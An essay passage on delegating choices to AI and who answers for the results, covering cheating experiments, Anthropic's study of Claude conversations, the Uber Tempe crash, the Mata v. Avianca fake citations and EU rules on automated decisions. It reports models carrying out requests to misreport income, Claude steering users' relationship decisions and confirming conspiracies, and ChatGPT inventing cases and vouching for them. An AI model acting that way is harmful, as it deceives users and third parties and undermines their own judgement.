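A judge who let a program pass sentence would be handing over a decision about someone else. People also hand over choices they would normally regard as their own, such as whether to cheat on their taxes or leave a partner. They may remain answerable for the results, in line with the slogan about outsourcing responsibility, without fully being authors of the choice. Roughly, a person is the author of a choice if it expresses what she wants and values, and she would stand by it as hers.

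Experiments on cheating suggest that delegation can let people get what they want without asking for it. In some conversations with chatbots, by contrast, people send messages that they later feel were not their own.

### Rolling dice for money

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans according to the die rolls they reported. Each person saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. Reporting honestly would have earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would have earned 60.

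Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it and instructed it in one of three ways. One group wrote rules for which number to report for each roll. Another chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
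|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through a general goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered the program could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

The 15% depends partly on how the researchers counted cheating. Anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating, whereas people who wrote rules had to choose a specific false number to be counted. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

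### Profit without asking for the lie

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by a conflict between two motives. Most people would like the money, but they also want to think of themselves as honest and to have others think so. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the roll is a one. Someone who turns the dial only asks for profit, and the program works out which rolls to misreport. Because she never asks for a false report, it is easier for her to go on believing that she is honest.

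This fits the large difference in cheating between people who wrote rules and people who set the dial. It doesn't explain why the rule writers cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves, since both groups had to be explicit. Köbis and colleagues had not expected that result. Perhaps writing one dishonest set of rules is easier than lying about one roll after another.

The chance to be vague doesn't seem to be enough to increase cheating, either. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. By their own account, they asked for cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, much the same as with explicit rules. The dial may have tempted more people because it offered profit as a ready-made setting, which could have suggested that the researchers didn't mind.

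The people who turned the dial were still responsible for the result. The only way to make more money from ten fixed rolls is to misreport them, so those who asked for maximum profit were asking for lies, even if they didn't think of it that way. They controlled the setting and had enough information to understand what it meant.

Outside the laboratory, people who set a vague goal can be truly unaware of how a program will pursue it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program that they say engaged in unlawful price fixing. It was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord might have bought it expecting it to find flats he was letting too cheaply, which is legal. If he is to blame, it is for not asking how the program worked, much like the loan officer who skipped her course.

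Delegation can also make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) report this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, for a game in which a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. People also use other people to avoid asking for something unpleasant themselves. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose someone to share out money for them, and tended to choose whoever would give away the least.

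### Agents that can refuse

A human agent can refuse a dishonest request. To find out how often people do, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 more participants and paid them to follow the written instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to language models.

In the die-roll task, the human agents carried out roughly 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 95%. The researchers then tried a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the amount they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25% of the requests to declare nothing, and models about 60%.

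Much of the gap in the tax task came from people who complied only partly. In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, human agents and the language model were equally likely, at 35%, to declare all the income when the instructions called for declaring none. But another 39% of the humans declared part of the income, compared with 4% of the model's responses. So a person who asks someone else to cheat may get a smaller fraud than she asked for, while a machine tends either to refuse or to carry out the whole request.

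People didn't ask machines to cheat much more than they asked humans to. The die-roll task showed no detectable difference. In the tax task, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans to declare 85.0%. The larger danger is that machines are more likely to comply, and that people will probably delegate more often as delegating gets cheaper.

The researchers also tested warnings on four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls worked best, provided it came at the end of the user's message. With every other warning in the die-roll task, including a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, the three newer models still cheated more often than not. In the tax task, milder warnings at the end of the message also worked on every model except Llama. A company would find it hard to rely on specific prohibitions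 because it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule against it. All four models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

### Asking Claude who is right

People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner may not know what they want, unlike the participants in these experiments, who knew they wanted a few more cents. The chatbot's answer can therefore influence the choice itself.

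Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three risks, on a scale from none to severe. The conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. Anthropic published these rates:

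| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The ratings measure potential harm. A user with a severe rating for actions, for instance, handed over many decisions in different parts of her life but may have been happy with all of them. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

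Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones and report that over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail this test only on the severe ones, which matter most here. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as precise.

In the severe cases about relationships, users asked Claude questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude had heard only one side of the story, but it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. According to the summaries, users consistently accepted these judgments, and some ended relationships because of them.

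Others had Claude write their messages. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users typically accepted the text with few or no changes, then came back with the other person's answer to ask what to say next. Most of them had asked for this help, so they were rarely passive.

### "It wasn't me"

A person can use somebody else's words and still be the author of a message. People choose birthday cards with printed verses, and a shy man may ask a friend to help him write to a woman he likes. If the words say what he means, the message is his. It is not fully his if he would not have said it, or if he never considered whether he meant it.

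Some of Claude's users decided afterwards that this had happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent lovers, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270.

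The true number could be much higher, because the study looked at each conversation separately and could count only what users typed. Someone who loses a friend over a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude. The number could also be lower, because a user who replies "perfect" may close the window, think again and write something else, which the transcript won't show.

For the same reason, the study can't show whether people gradually get worse at judging such things for themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites it, along with other work, to argue that interactions people find satisfying can still weaken their independence. That may be true, but only a study that followed the same users over time could establish it.

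There is better evidence that users find these conversations satisfying, from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

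These ratings matter because companies can use such feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested how this might affect risky responses, using 360 invented prompts and a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers that this model scored highly didn't make risky responses much more or less common. So its scores didn't favor them as strongly as users' ratings might lead us to expect, but didn't discourage them either.

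Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, when they wrote the paper, and Anthropic's models both took part in the conversations and rated them. The company doesn't seem to have hidden bad results, since the findings are unflattering, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether "severe" was the right label. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

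### Feeling responsible

If the explanation for the die-roll results is right, people who turned the dial should have felt less guilty about each lie than people who told it themselves. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty they felt about their bonus, how responsible they felt for their choices and how much control they thought they had, but found no clear way to interpret the answers. The participants' behaviour fits the explanation, but their answers neither confirm it nor rule it out.

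Group averages would be hard to interpret because the groups cheated at such different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest people rate their guilt at 1 on a seven-point scale, while cheaters rate it at 6 if they lied themselves and 3 if they used the dial. If 5% of people who reported for themselves cheated and 85% of people who used the dial did, average guilt would be 1.25 in the first group and 2.7 in the second. Average guilt would be more than twice as high with the dial, even though each cheater felt half as guilty. A better test would have everyone make the same choice, some directly and some through a machine, and then ask how responsible they felt.

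People don't seem especially eager to use machines as cover for cheating. After doing the die-roll or tax task themselves and delegating it to both humans and machines, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

Some of the Claude users who wrote "it wasn't me" also blamed themselves. They disowned the words but felt no less responsible for sending them. That seems about right, since they had read the message and could have decided not to send it, although a person in a crisis may deserve less blame for a bad decision. The recipient can also reasonably ask the sender to explain the message, and the sender may struggle to do so, like the students who couldn't quote their own essays.

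Other users had more reason for regret but felt none. Some came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, then confronted the supposed conspirators or ended relationships, and most of them went on believing. People have to know they made a mistake to feel responsible for it, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them makes them less likely to realize it.

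## A test driver and a lawyer who answered for a machine's error

A court can punish someone for missing a machine's mistake whether or not they feel responsible for it. After a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat, who had a few seconds to catch the car's mistake. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, a mistake the lawyers had weeks to find.

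### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this record of how the software classified Herzberg:

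| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane |
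| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected her when she was about 350 feet away. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never calculated that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

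The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, and Uber had limited both. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its own software waited one second after detecting an emergency, without braking or alerting the operator. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

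Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But tests by a British research centre, using a real car and a dummy, also suggested the system would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

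### What the operator and the company did

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds.

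The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

But the board also criticised the company at length. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Until the autumn before the crash, it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software was doing. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In those they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. There is no sign that anybody checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award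 for the last quarter of 2017.

The board concluded that Uber had not done enough to counter automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less when it rarely fails. The board listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

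None of this settled who was legally to blame. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and doesn't assign fault. American law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### One criminal case

A prosecutor from another county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had worked with the company before. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part but didn't explain why. Polk also recommended that an expert analyse the video of the crash, which probably didn't accurately show what a person in the driver's seat could have seen.

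Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge.

Her lawyers disputed part of the story. They said the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet that controlled the test, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which version was true. If she was reading work messages, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame for distracting her.

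### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for a human operator who protects a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system she had little control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying the reactor with cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

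Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered nothing. People mainly blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the facts came out slowly, over months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians couldn't have seen that anything was wrong. She expects moral crumple zones to form in the days after a well-publicised accident, when people know who was present but not yet how the system worked.

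The Tempe crash followed that pattern. Within days, television stations showed video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The first official account of the software's failures came out two months later.

Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and some of the NTSB's findings make Vasquez a less sympathetic example. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with bad information. The programme began streaming at 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached a public road. The monotony of that trip therefore can't explain why she started it, although she had already completed the same route 73 times. Uber had also told its operators in their first week of training not to use phones. In Holly Smith's terms, looking away was a benighting act, a lapse that left her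 ignorant of the danger. Some philosophers blame people for such a lapse only if they knew it was wrong, and they would have less reason than usual to excuse her.

Blaming Vasquez was therefore not a mistake, but Elish's idea is more useful for judging whether she should have been the only one to face punishment. Either an attentive operator or a working emergency brake would probably have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing it, then relied on one person to stay attentive, which, according to the NTSB, research has consistently found people are very poor at. Uber also had cameras that could have shown whether she was paying attention.

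The metaphor is misleading in one respect. A real crumple zone absorbs force that would otherwise reach the passengers, but Vasquez's guilt didn't reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed quantity. The decision not to prosecute Uber also came before she was charged, so her conviction can't have protected the company. Uber did face some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and Arizona stopped its tests.

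A clearer example of a moral crumple zone would be an operator who faced the same charge after watching the road throughout and having only two seconds to react when she needed three. Elish was writing about how the public assigns blame and set aside questions of legal liability.

### A verdict that divided the fault

A criminal jury must find each defendant guilty or not guilty, but a civil jury can divide responsibility between several parties, as one in Miami did in August 2025.

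The case concerned an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

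Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed $243 million, far more than McGee's share of about $86 million, even though McGee bore more of the fault.

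Tesla disputes the amount as well as the verdict. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla takes this to mean three times its own share, which would cap the punitive damages at $129 million and the total at $172 million. The plaintiffs take it to mean three times the full compensation of $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million and leave the jury's $200 million punitive award in place.

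The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

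If the verdict survives, a court will have held a careless driver mostly at fault and the manufacturer partly liable. That can't show that the criminal case in Arizona was wrongly decided, because civil liability generally requires less proof than a conviction. Uber also had, if anything, more control than Tesla over whether its driver paid attention, because it selected, trained and filmed Vasquez, whereas Tesla sold McGee a product and couldn't choose who drove it.

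### Mata v. Avianca

The lawyers in New York had far more control over their mistake. Their client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help Mata. It supplied several that did not exist, with names, dates and quotations. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response citing these decisions on 1 March 2023.

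LoDuca read it for style and didn't look up any of the cases. Schwartz tried to find one of them, failed, and assumed it was somewhere he couldn't search. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, which was not an independent check, and it said yes.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the decisions. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The plaintiff's lawyers went back to ChatGPT and filed what it gave them.

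In his ruling that June, Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help was not inherently improper, but that existing federal rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. A lawyer who signs a document certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that his claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after they had good reason to doubt them. He indicated that he would have viewed the matter differently if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. He ordered them and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each real judge named in ChatGPT's output as the author of an invented opinion.

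The term "moral crumple zone" does not fit these lawyers, who chose the tool and could have looked up each case in a few minutes. Their opponents also pointed out the problem almost six weeks before the lawyers filed the copies, while the software in Tempe gave Vasquez a fifth of a second's warning.

### After the rule was plain

The ruling made news around the world, and professional bodies soon set out lawyers' duties when using AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and check the output as much as the tool and task require. In June 2025 the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It warned that penalties could range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the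 worst cases, referral to the police.

Invented cases kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about them, and by October 2025 it had more than 400 entries from around the world. Many involved people representing themselves, but many also involved lawyers.

Some judges responded with heavier penalties. In May 2025 a retired judge overseeing part of an insurance case in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He had found their arguments persuasive until he looked up the decisions they cited and discovered that some didn't exist. In July Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, publicly reprimanded three lawyers defending a former head of the state's prisons, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers effectively, there wouldn't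 be so many earlier cases to cite.

### Why the threat of a penalty may not work

A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers suggests why fines might fail. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check a document, she values that time at $100, and the fine for an invented case is $5,000. If she considers only her own costs, checking is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of a fine is above 2%. If she thinks the chance is one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $100,000. If it doesn't occur to her that the cases could be invented, no fine would make her check. Schwartz said he hadn't known ChatGPT could make up cases.

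By 2025 few lawyers could credibly say the same, but some didn't check because they believed someone else had. In Alabama, one of the three lawyers added the citations with ChatGPT, and the other two put their names to the documents without verifying the citations. In one of the cases before the High Court in London, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 decisions cited didn't exist. A second person is little protection if each relies on the other, as in the flight experiments, where pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

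The law can also put pressure on organisations, which are better placed than most individuals to prevent repeated mistakes. The High Court called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough. In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers similarly argues that liability encourages manufacturers to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Its members earn their living from such lawsuits, but the argument is reasonable, since the company, unlike the driver, can redesign the car.

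Companies also change for reasons other than liability. Uber wasn't prosecuted, but after the crash it put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped its own software from delaying the brakes. Bad publicity, the suspension of its tests and the federal investigation may all have contributed to these changes.

### The filings nobody counts

The growing list of invented cases is poor evidence that penalties have failed, because it includes only documents in which someone found a problem. The list omits a lawyer who read about Schwartz, checked her citations and deleted a false one.

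Suppose lawyers in some country file 10,000 documents with the help of AI in one year, and 100 contain an invented case. Two years later they file 100,000, and 300 contain one. The number of bad documents has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.3%. Penalties and better software might each explain part of the fall. Outside this example, the actual rate could also have risen, because nobody knows how many documents used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Judges and opposing lawyers probably look harder now than they did before 2023, which would increase the number of known cases even if lawyers hadn't changed.

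Researchers could test whether penalties work by checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction. They could also compare courts where the sanction was widely reported with courts where it wasn't. The earlier experiments on accountability give some reason to expect an effect, since students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. But those students knew someone would question them soon afterwards, while a lawyer may file for years without anyone checking her citations.

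The Tempe case can't settle the matter either. A distracted operator killed someone despite a ban on phones and the threat of dismissal, but nobody counted how many others put their phones away because of the ban.

Some safeguards work even if no one fears a penalty. Uber's new cameras alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Similarly, a court could check each citation against a legal database when a lawyer files a document, and return the document immediately if a cited case doesn't exist. That would have stopped Schwartz's filing on the first day. It would not catch a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument, because someone has to read the decision to find that out.

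## A German credit score and European law on human decisions

A lawyer can look up a case that ChatGPT cites, but a bank employee can't check a credit score from another company in the same way, because that company usually keeps its method secret. If she refuses a loan because of the score, her name is on the refusal, but it is unclear whether she or the software made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered that question in a German case in 2023.

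### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its software gives each person a score for how likely she is to do something, such as repay a loan, on the assumption that she will behave as people with similar characteristics have behaved.

A woman known in the court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

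OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU had never interpreted that article.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side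 and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to leave an easy way out. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated a number, and the bank could say that an employee had made the decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges rejected SCHUFA's half of that defence. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
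2. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
3. SCHUFA's software calculates the score automatically.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects her significantly.
5. So calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

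The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give OQ the information it held, and the bank generally wouldn't have that information even if it had a duty to provide it.

As the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling means that the agency, and not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22. The ruling did not give OQ her loan or make SCHUFA's scores illegal. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. It had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

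### Relying on a score or agreeing with it

The ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how a bank uses its scores. The same score could count as a decision if the bank follows it automatically, but only as advice if staff read the file. SCHUFA may not know which of these a bank does, and the bank has an obvious reason to say that its staff make their own judgments.

A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether employees rely on it either. Suppose that two banks each refuse 98% of applicants with low scores. At the first, employees look only at the score. At the second, they study each file before they see the score, and reach the same conclusion because the score is usually right. Only the employees at the first bank rely on the score. The CJEU didn't have to distinguish between these cases, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score determined the outcome,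 but other courts will have to.

The ruling covers only duties under data protection law. An employee who refuses a loan without reading the file may deserve blame even if Article 22 treats the decision as SCHUFA's.

### An explanation that someone can use

The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much an agency must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. An Austrian case did more to settle it. A mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

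The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). She can ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in the words of the ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

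This could have helped the baker, whom the bank's program confused with a bankrupt namesake. If the bank had told him that the program would have approved the loan without the bankruptcy, he would have spotted the mistake at once, though he would have learned nothing from a list of the program's 200 weights. He knows that he has never been bankrupt, while the loan officer would have to find that out.

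Explanations are less useful when the facts are right and the applicant objects to how the program weighs them. The baker might learn that he would have got the loan if he had lived in another district, but he would still need someone with the authority to decide that this was a bad reason to refuse him.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 does little to ensure that the person who intervenes can do it well. The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

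Article 14 is mainly about how the provider, the company that develops a system, must design it. Its first paragraph requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and particularly those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. Under the third, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must build them in, specify what the organisation using the system must do, or do both.

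The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The examples are for the loan officer.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that scores are less reliable for people with irregular incomes |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that she may trust the score too readily |
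| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 640 means a 2% or a 20% chance of default |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the baker's loan despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar | Halt the program when it starts refusing everyone |

A fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

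Clause (b) is unusual because few laws name a psychological bias. But it only requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and the flight simulator study and the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggested that awareness is a weak defence.

Clause (d) is stronger because it rules out a system whose output nobody can reverse. But the loan officer, who can technically reverse a refusal, still has only ninety seconds to find a reason to do so.

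Article 26 partly deals with that problem. It covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the bank. The bank must:

- follow the provider's instructions,
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative,
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it seems to pose a serious risk,
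- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

An officer who needs a manager's approval for every exception arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, and ninety seconds per letter hardly provides the required support. But the article doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per person, so a court or regulator would have to decide that these conditions fall short.

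These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until December 2027, the baker has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind are a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. European regulators, for example, say a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision and should consider all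 relevant data.

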